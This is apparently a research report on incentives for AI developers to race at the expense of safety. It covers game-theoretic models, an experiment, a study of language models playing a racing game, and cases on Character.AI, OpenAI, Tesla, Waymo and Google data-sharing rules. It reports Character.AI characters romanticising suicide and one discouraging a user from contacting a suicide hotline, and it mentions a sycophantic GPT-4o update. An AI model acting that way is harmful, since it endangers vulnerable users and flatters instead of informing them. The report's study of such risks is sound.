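If one of two companies moved ten more people from safety to speed, its chance of being first would rise from 50 to 52.4 percent, but the chance of its AGI being safe would fall from 80 to 76 percent. Its chance of being both first and safe would fall from 40 to 39.8 percent, so it keeps those people on safety.

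With three companies, each puts 40 percent of its people on speed instead of 33 percent, because it can now take the win from two rivals instead of one. But most of the extra danger in this example comes from dividing the safety staff among more companies. If the three companies had still put a third of their people on speed, each would have had 133 safety researchers, and the first AGI would have been safe 53 percent of the time. The third company would therefore add much less danger if all three shared their safety findings.

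Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the expected value of reaching AGI, for the company that does so, is positive below a critical number of companies and negative above it. Companies race even when it is negative. Asked why, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing", in an article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan makes the same argument about shared disasters, but here the number of competitors determines whether companies race towards an expected loss.

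When every company gets more money or computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk that it is catastrophic falls if there are fewer companies than the critical number and rises if there are more. When few companies compete, extra resources let them do more safety work alongside their capability work, so restricting their access to computing power could increase the risk.

Greater danger may make developers less careful even without rivals. Tan cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

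### Racing for a prize and ignoring rivals' losses

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, distinguishes two reasons why labs might go too fast. The first is that the lab that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize. The second is that if a lab's haste leads to a catastrophe, the other labs lose everything too, but the lab considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go.

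The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Three labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent and lets the labs choose how much goes to capability research. When capability research gets 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

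A lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent arrives only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18, because computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the labs do. Delay reduces the danger by giving safety research more time to produce results, and an extra year cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also means the world spends more months exposed to AI that is already dangerous.

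Gan measures total danger by the cumulative hazard *H*. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance means an *H* of about 1.39. How much would another month of delay have to reduce *H* before a lab would accept it?

Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent to a lab because it gets its money sooner and another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize improve, for a total of 2.75 percent. But the lab counts only a third of the harm its speed does to the three labs together, so it accepts a month's delay only if that would reduce the danger by three times that total, or 8.25 percent (a fall of 0.0825 in *H*). If a common rule slowed all three labs equally, their odds would not change and everyone's losses would count, so the labs as a group would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent.

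Gan also works out what would happen if only one of the two causes were present:

| | Reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Being early doesn't help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts its rivals' losses | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
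| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The risk is 75 percent when labs race and 6 percent under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab already counts its rivals' losses, removing the contest lowers the risk from 33 to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because ignoring rivals' losses triples the effect of every other reason to hurry, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

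In Gan's model, a fourth lab would make the other three race harder. Two labs would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95 percent, all but the fixed safety share, and face an 81 percent chance. Unlike Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan gives each additional lab its own computing power instead of splitting a fixed pool. These figures assume that total danger depends on how fast the labs go, not how many there are. If each extra lab adds its own danger, the labs may devote less to research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

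Because the safety share is fixed, this race takes computing power from customers, not from safety research. Much less safety research still gets done, because there is less time for it. After 18 months, safety research has cut the danger of a system of any given capability by 79 percent, and after 69 months by more than 99 percent. A lab could therefore truthfully say that it hadn't cut its safety budget, even though racing had reduced the amount of safety research done before the most dangerous systems arrived.

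Forcing the labs to spend more on safety lowers the risk, but they respond by speeding up. If all three have to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety, they put the other 75 percent into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if the labs also had to follow a common rule on research.

### One cautious lab, or three that publish everything

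If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals respond to a believable promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when one lab does if the prize is large enough compared with what a lab would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. The main example is exactly on the boundary, so rivals wouldn't react to a very small slowdown. Even in theory, then, it is an open question whether one company's caution spreads to the others.

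Open publication works much better in Gan's model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed doesn't help anyone win the prize. Each lab's research also moves all three labs forward together, so each lab weighs the extra danger against the earlier arrival in the same proportion as the group would. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them to.

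This is compatible with the finding that public knowledge of each lab's progress can make a race more dangerous. Learning that a rival is slightly ahead gives a lab a reason to hurry, but sharing everything the rival has found out removes that reason, because the lab is no longer behind.

However, the result requires immediate and complete publication. If the labs publish late, each has a head start until it publishes, and if they keep some research private, they have a reason to race on that research. Gan also leaves out foreign labs, which could use the findings too. The catastrophe in the model comes from AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, so the model doesn't cover the danger of someone deliberately using the published findings to build a weapon.

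### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions, taken from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend 50 percent on research, then set the importance of a head start to produce that figure. With that setting, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow labs down if they would otherwise race at this speed, but it is no evidence that they will.

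The 69-month delay also requires labs to nearly stop capability research. If a common rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the best such rule would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if this is done first and 20 percent if it is done second, an average of 44 percent. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize, because they want their money sooner and ignore their rivals' losses. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure should be higher than in general forecasts because the model assumes development at full speed, but 75 percent still looks extreme compared with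 the survey results.

Changing the length of the takeoff period affects the comparison less. If racing labs would take 36 months instead of 18, a common rule would lengthen the period to 84 months. If they would take less than about 13 months, they would not choose to put 50 percent into research, however important a head start is assumed to be. With the original value for that importance, they would race even harder, putting 95 percent into research in the 9-month and 12-month cases.

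Most of the benefit of slowing down depends on safety research making steady progress. If that research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. People who disagree about pacing may therefore disagree more about how much another year of safety research would achieve than about competition.

### What a data loop would change

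None of these models includes user data, so the effect of a data feedback loop has to be inferred from how the models work. The loop could raise the prize for being first, which makes a race more dangerous, but it could also widen the gap between the leader and the rest, which may make the race safer.

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises with the size of the winner's prize. In the main example, the prize makes up half of the industry's value, and the labs keep the rest regardless of who wins. The labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the prize made up only a quarter of the value, they would put in 8 percent and face a 49 percent chance. If it made up three-quarters, they would put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. A data loop that let the winner keep most of the industry's customers would make the prize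 larger. But the prize in the model goes to a lab that builds an AI better than any human scientist, and chatbot data might have little effect on who keeps the market after that.

A wide gap helps because the leader can spend part of its lead on safety. A company that is a year ahead can test its system for six months and still be first. Greater enmity has the opposite effect, and the two effects can be compared using Armstrong and colleagues' rule that, when everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.4. Suppose the companies realise that the winner will get a strong data loop, so that losing becomes worse and enmity rises to 0.75. The leader's safety level falls to 0.27. If its data later widen the gap to 0.45, its safety level rises to 0.6.

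If this is right, the most dangerous time is when companies already expect a lasting lead but nobody has one yet. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model of market tipping is consistent with this, since any race in it happens while both companies can still win.

However, a secure leader may not use its lead to take more safety precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team which causes a disaster loses everything it had to gain, but a company that pays for only part of the damage has less reason to be careful, no matter how far ahead it is. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the leader invests less in quality once its position is secure, and it might also invest less in safety.

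Companies that are behind can be dangerous too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study rival states and find that a laggard that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. An intensely hostile laggard may use it while still behind. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of the same work found that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A company facing bankruptcy because a rival has captured the market could, like a hostile state, have little to lose by gambling on an unsafe system.

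Which of a data loop's two effects is stronger depends on what companies believe as well as on the data. Companies respond to the prize as soon as they expect it, but the gap widens only if the data do keep the leader ahead. Hagiu thinks many executives overestimate what user data can do. If so, companies will race for a secure lead that the winner won't have, and the winner will then face too much competition to slow down.

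## What do people and companies do when they face this choice?

The models so far assume that developers work out what benefits them most and then do it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to race each other to see how they behave. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment.

### A race for two pounds

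Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed against one other participant. In every round, both chose a Safe or an Unsafe move without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. If both played Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

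The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan around a known final round. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split it.

A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk.

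By these rules an average race lasts nine rounds. One player's expected points in such a race are:

| Maximum risk | Both always play Safe | Both always play Unsafe | Plays Unsafe once, and the rival never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At 60 and 90 percent, this is a race to the bottom. Both players do much better if both stay Safe, but a player can beat a rival who always plays Safe by playing Unsafe just once. At 10 percent, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones, so the race doesn't leave the players themselves worse off.

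People played Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and about 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they weren't, even though two players who always play Unsafe lose far more at 90. Before playing, each person also chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip for either 2 or 70. The researchers had predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect how often they played Unsafe, but their choice of gamble didn't predict how they played.

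The higher rate in the 10 percent group is harder to interpret. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. The odds of an Unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. A player who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 70 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. This resembles the fear-of-missing-out incentive, in which a company's reason to hurry depends on whether its rival is hurrying.

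The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. That result is barely significant, and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. When a player had just played Unsafe and their rival Safe, the estimated odds of another Unsafe move rose slightly with the player's lead. A simpler analysis, which assumes that position has the same effect in all these situations, also shows slightly more Unsafe play by those in front, though this too could be chance.

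A losing player has another reason to take risks, because under the game's rules only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose can therefore play Unsafe and collect the higher pay in each round without expecting a setback, even with no hope of catching up. A real company in second place doesn't have that protection, since its product can still hurt people and bring lawsuits.

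Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals' moves and race position only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that the analysis doesn't establish cause and effect. The experiment also had no group of people developing alone, so it can't measure how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra points.

The game has no data loop either. Each step takes a leader and a follower equally far, so being ahead never makes it easier to get further ahead. If the leader's steps got longer as its lead grew, an early Unsafe move would be worth more than a late one, and a player who fell behind might give up sooner. In the game, a setback means the winner loses everything but no one outside the race is harmed, whereas a real developer may bear only part of the damage. The stakes were also small. Participants risked a couple of pounds, while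 a manager who delays a product may be risking a career.

### Language models in the same race

A month later Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. Fernández Domingos and Han were both among the authors. Seven models played 60 games each, counting each player's side of a race as one game. The average share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds was:

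| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Geminis. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the games by their sequence of moves and found eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven. Three of the patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games, and two covered nearly all of the games played by the two Claude models.

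The best predictor of an Unsafe choice also varied between models. It was the rival's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, the gap between the companies for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano normally chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). When the researchers described its company's executive as fond of gambling, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

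Some models may not have understood the game well. In the main check, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Renaming the moves P and Q and changing the story around them shifted its rate of Unsafe play by up to 34 percentage points, although the payoffs stayed the same. Qwen wasn't one of the seven models in the comparison, and those models may have understood more. Still, the results of simulating an AI race with these models would depend heavily on the choice of model and the description of the game, so the models are poor stand-ins for managers.

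### Character.AI's bet on a data loop

Managers rarely write down why they chose a launch date, which makes real cases hard to interpret. Character.AI is an unusually useful case because its main investor described the data loop in writing. The company runs an app where people chat with AI characters, many made by other users. Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas founded it in 2021. In March 2023, a $150 million investment led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz valued it at $1 billion.

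The firm was attracted to Character.AI because it thought data were scarce, so companies that used people's engagement to keep improving their models, in a "magical data feedback loop", would be among the biggest winners (a16z, 2023). It also liked that Character.AI had trained its own model from scratch and dealt directly with its customers. The firm thought the loop was already working, and reported that users spent two hours a day on the app.

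Shazeer gave different reasons for moving fast. He told a16z that an AI doctor would have to launch slowly because false information could do harm, but an AI friend could launch fast because making things up was part of the entertainment. He wanted to push ahead immediately, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems". He told TIME that he had left Google because a start-up could move faster, and that he wanted to get the technology to billions of users.

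There is good evidence that the founder wanted speed and that the investor believed in the data loop, but we can only infer a connection between the two. Nothing Shazeer said in these interviews suggests that he launched early to collect data before a rival could. He talked about demand, ambition and how little harm he thought an imaginary friend could do. Revenue is an unlikely motive for launching early, since subscriptions still brought in only about $0.6 million a month in January 2024 and the app had no advertising until mid-2025. Pressure to justify a billion-dollar valuation is more plausible, but it would explain fast growth after the investment better than the original launch.

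### What the lawsuits alleged

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had killed himself that year after months of intimate conversations with the app's characters. Garcia argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused her son's breakdown and death, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026). More families sued, and Character.AI settled the cases in early 2026 for an undisclosed amount. The settlements did not establish what caused the deaths.

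Some of the evidence about safety comes from outside the lawsuits. The company said its app was safe for children aged 13 and over. Shortly after Garcia sued, journalists at Futurism, where Dupré works, found many characters devoted to suicide. Some claimed expertise in preventing it but drew users into scenes that romanticised it. One discouraged a reporter from contacting a suicide hotline. Dupré describes the company's moderation as deeply reactive.

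The findings support the view that Character.AI released its product without adequate protection for children, but they don't establish that competition was the reason. A company with no rivals might have made the same mistake if it believed, as Shazeer did, that entertainment was a low-risk use. The belief that an AI friend could launch quickly also depended on the assumption that the main danger was false statements, while the lawsuits were mostly about emotional dependence and abuse.

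In October 2025 the company began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18, and over several months it ended them entirely. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called these steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. The restrictions came three years after the app opened and a year after Garcia's lawsuit. The app had been very popular with users under 18, so in this case safety directly reduced the use that a data loop depends on.

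### Why the data didn't save the company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its new chief executive, Colin Adams, described its finances in a sworn statement, which Rijo (2026) covers in detail in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users averaged about two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, nearly half of it from advertising, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

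That is about 44 cents of revenue per monthly user. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing a report on the same statement, says the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Computing alone therefore cost more than the company earned.

In most models of data loops, companies get data from their customers at no extra cost. At Character.AI, every conversation also used computing power, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. Two hours of chat a day gave the company an enormous amount of data to learn from but also a large computing bill. The loop would have benefited the company only if better conversations had raised revenue faster than longer conversations raised costs.

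The company also gave up part of what had attracted its investor when, to save money, it stopped developing its own general model and began fine-tuning open-weight ones. Its conversations could still help with the fine-tuning, but any rival could start from the same open models.

The lawsuits made things worse. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes Adams blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings also indicate the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Koebler notes that other AI companies have survived by repeatedly raising money or by drawing on advertising profits. Lawsuits and regulators had frightened investors away from Character.AI, so its safety record may have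 hurt it most by cutting off money that might have kept it going.

This is strong evidence that a lead in data doesn't guarantee a profit, but weaker evidence that data can't keep users, because 12 million people were still using the app. They may have stayed because the characters had learned what people liked, or because the app held their own characters and chat histories, which would make switching harder even if the characters had learned nothing.

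Early success also paid off without requiring a lasting lead. In 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, as Dupré also reports, and Shazeer returned to Google. Founders who expect that a bigger company may pay well for a fast-growing start-up have a reason to grow fast, even if they doubt it will stay ahead.

### Selling the conversations

When Character.AI went bankrupt, its users' conversations became something to sell. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the site anoni.net, describes the first dispute over them. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, and so did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer the data. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman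 but didn't require one.

Objections grew as the auction approached. The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. Oregon's Department of Justice complained that the buyer would not have to delete a person's data on request (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). State attorneys general also said that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

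Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, made the opening bid of $10 million. The judge allowed the bid on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's announcement, values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Character.AI says the buyer will keep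 the app running and adult users will keep their chats, so this isn't a sale to a data broker. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. It still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

The price gives a rough idea of what the data were worth. The buyer gets the brand, the apps, the AI models and the adult users' conversations for $32 million, about 3 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. Even if the conversations accounted for the whole price, that would be less than $2 for each of the adult US accounts. A forced sale of a loss-making business with angry regulators will bring a low price, so the same data might be worth more to a healthy company. But if four years of conversations had given their owner a lead that rivals couldn't match, buyers would probably have offered more.

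### Shorter testing at OpenAI

Competition is easier to see in two reports about OpenAI, though both rely heavily on unnamed sources. The company announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. One person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

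In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's new model o3 had less than a week for their safety checks. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to pressure from rivals. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. METR, an outside group, said publicly that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

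A shorter test can be as good as a longer one, because software can try thousands of prompts overnight that would take people months. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. More time would help less if nobody is looking for the right problem, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released that same month.

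The desire for user data doesn't explain this haste well. OpenAI already had far more users than its competitors, so waiting a few more weeks would have barely reduced its lead in data. It more likely announced a model the day before Google's conference to attract attention, and through it customers and investors, though this is an inference from the dates.

### Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars are the closest thing to a comparison between collecting data from customers and releasing in stages. Gans and his co-authors described Tesla's early choice to learn on real roads. Tesla put driver-assistance software into customers' cars in 2015 and began testing a more ambitious version, Full Self-Driving, with selected customers in 2020. By the end of 2022, it had opened the test to anyone in North America who bought the software, though drivers still had to watch the road. Waymo, owned by Google's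 parent company, started with trained drivers in its own cars. It then typically offered driverless rides to employees, then invited passengers, and finally the public, one city at a time.

Tesla had far more cars on the road, but Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor each ride. Having more customer data therefore didn't enable Tesla to launch first. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla chose a harder technical problem. It relied on cameras without the laser sensors that Waymo uses, and wanted software that could drive almost anywhere.

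Official records show that learning on customers caused harm. In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that closed in April 2024, the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that Full Self-Driving had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights.

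Waymo's researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. But in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. These figures don't show whether Waymo or Tesla is safer, because Tesla's Autopilot shares the driving with a person and the NHTSA's crash counts don't include miles driven.

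Data are a more believable motive for Tesla than for OpenAI, because real roads produce rare events that are hard to stage. But Tesla also charged up to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving in 2022, so early release brought in money as well as data. That year Elon Musk said solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot and being worth almost nothing, which suggests that investors' expectations mattered too. Waymo had a rich parent company and no customers who had already paid for the software, so it could wait more easily.

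Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows that a company can hurry without collecting data from customers' cars. It ran its own fleet, as Waymo did, and expanded quickly in San Francisco to compete with Waymo. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and insiders told the New York Times that the company had put speed ahead of safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

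## Can data-sharing, liability and release rules reduce the incentive to rush?

To discourage AI companies from rushing, a government can shrink the lead an early launch brings, raise what a company pays when its system does harm, or forbid launches that don't meet a standard. The model by Choi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a smaller lead would help. In the example with a 55 percent chance of danger, launching was the dominant strategy only if the early entrant kept more than about 81 percent of the market. When the early entrant kept less than 65 percent, both companies waited.

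Suppose the first company to launch would keep a 90 percent share, 40 points more than an even split, and a quarter of that lead comes from its users' data. If the law made it share all of those data, its share would fall to 80 percent. Launching would no longer be each company's best choice regardless of what its rival did, but each would still launch if it expected its rival to. If data account for only a tenth of the lead, the share would fall to 86 percent and both companies would race as before. A data-sharing rule can do little about a lead that comes mostly from business contracts.

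### The American search case

The most important sharing rules so far concern Google's search records. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that these contracts denied rivals the scale they needed to improve.

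In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to remedy its search monopoly by helping "Qualified Competitors". Google has to give them part of its index of web pages and records of which links people click and how long they hover over them. It also has to supply them with search results under five-year licences, so that a new engine can serve people while it builds its own technology. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because he found that lawful conduct, such as building a better search engine, had also helped it stay dominant.

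Mehta included generative AI so that Google couldn't carry its dominance in search into the new market. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that December with the final judgment, requires that one of an AI product's main functions be answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. Competitors must also meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and show each year that they still plan to compete. Mehta named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble requalifying.

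Google appealed in January 2026. According to MLex (2026), Mehta refused in May to suspend the sharing order during the appeal, because sharing was still months away and nobody could yet say what harm it might do. The Justice Department must give 45 days' warning before any competitor gets access, and Google can then ask again for a suspension. The government has also appealed, and wants the court to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, still listed it as unscheduled.

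Even if the order survives, it may not achieve much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the judge took good ideas from the government's proposals but narrowed them so much that they may not work. The simulation by Allcott and colleagues is more discouraging, because giving Bing all of Google's data didn't reduce Google's simulated market share.

### Europe's order on search data

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share search data since March 2024. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) describes how little rivals got from Google's first attempt. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This threshold and a second one removed at least 90 percent of distinct queries and 30 to 40 percent of all searches. The remaining queries were mostly popular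 ones, on which even Cliqz had done well. The records were four and a half months old on average, and a full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. The one company that signed up bought only a small sample.

In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share much more data with rivals, starting in January 2027. The data can be as little as seven days old, and rivals pay Google's costs of sharing plus a reasonable return, rather than a price based on what the data are worth to them.

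Chatbots with search functions qualify for the data. Google had argued that they are virtual assistants, not search engines, but the European Commission replied that their web search component crawls, indexes and ranks pages as any search engine does. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lets chatbot companies use the data to improve how an assistant searches the web but not to train a general-purpose model. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must have offered search there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million.

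A second decision, described in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), deals with distribution. By July 2027, Google must let people start a rival assistant by voice on Android phones and let that assistant carry out tasks in other apps, as Gemini can. This may matter more to a new assistant than the search data, because a phone's built-in assistant reaches people who would never look for another one.

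Google has appealed both European decisions, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*.

The American and European orders both help chatbot companies without requiring them to share their own data. OpenAI, for example, may receive Google's click data but doesn't have to share its users' conversations with ChatGPT. The orders therefore reduce Google's advantage over other AI companies but do little to reduce what one of those companies gains by launching before another. They may also attract more competitors, which makes a race more dangerous in most of the models of safety spending. A sharing rule would slow the race among chatbot companies only if it applied to whichever of them got ahead and they knew this before choosing their launch dates.

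### What forced sharing costs

Hagiu and Wright object that forced sharing can weaken competition. Suppose a newcomer loses $5 on each user of its free plan but expects to gain $8 from what it learns from that user. If the law lets it buy equivalent data from the leader for $1, it has less reason to offer the free plan. Users lose a good deal, and the leader faces less competition until the newcomer catches up. Hagiu and Wright conclude that customers could end up better or worse off.

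This side effect is partly good for safety. A newcomer that can get data later is under less pressure to sign up users now, so it can test for longer. But it may also invest less in learning from its own users, including about the faults that only they would find.

AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* raises a similar worry that competitors could free-ride on Google's work under the American court order. The European Commission lets each company access the data for only five years, partly to prevent free-riding, and forbids systematic copying of Google's results. Google also does not share its algorithms.

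Sharing has a privacy cost as well. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told AP, in *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), that the order would expose Europeans' private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation. In April Google said that its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches to named people under the Commission's draft rules, including some about pregnancy. (Google had also paid several of the people and groups that answered the Commission's public consultation, PPC Land reports, but that doesn't make the technical objection wrong.)

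Under the final rules, Google must remove names, street addresses and other rare terms, drop unusually long queries, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, type of device and language. Contracts forbid recipients from trying to identify anyone, and independent auditors check each recipient every year. The Commission considers the remaining risk of identification insignificant.

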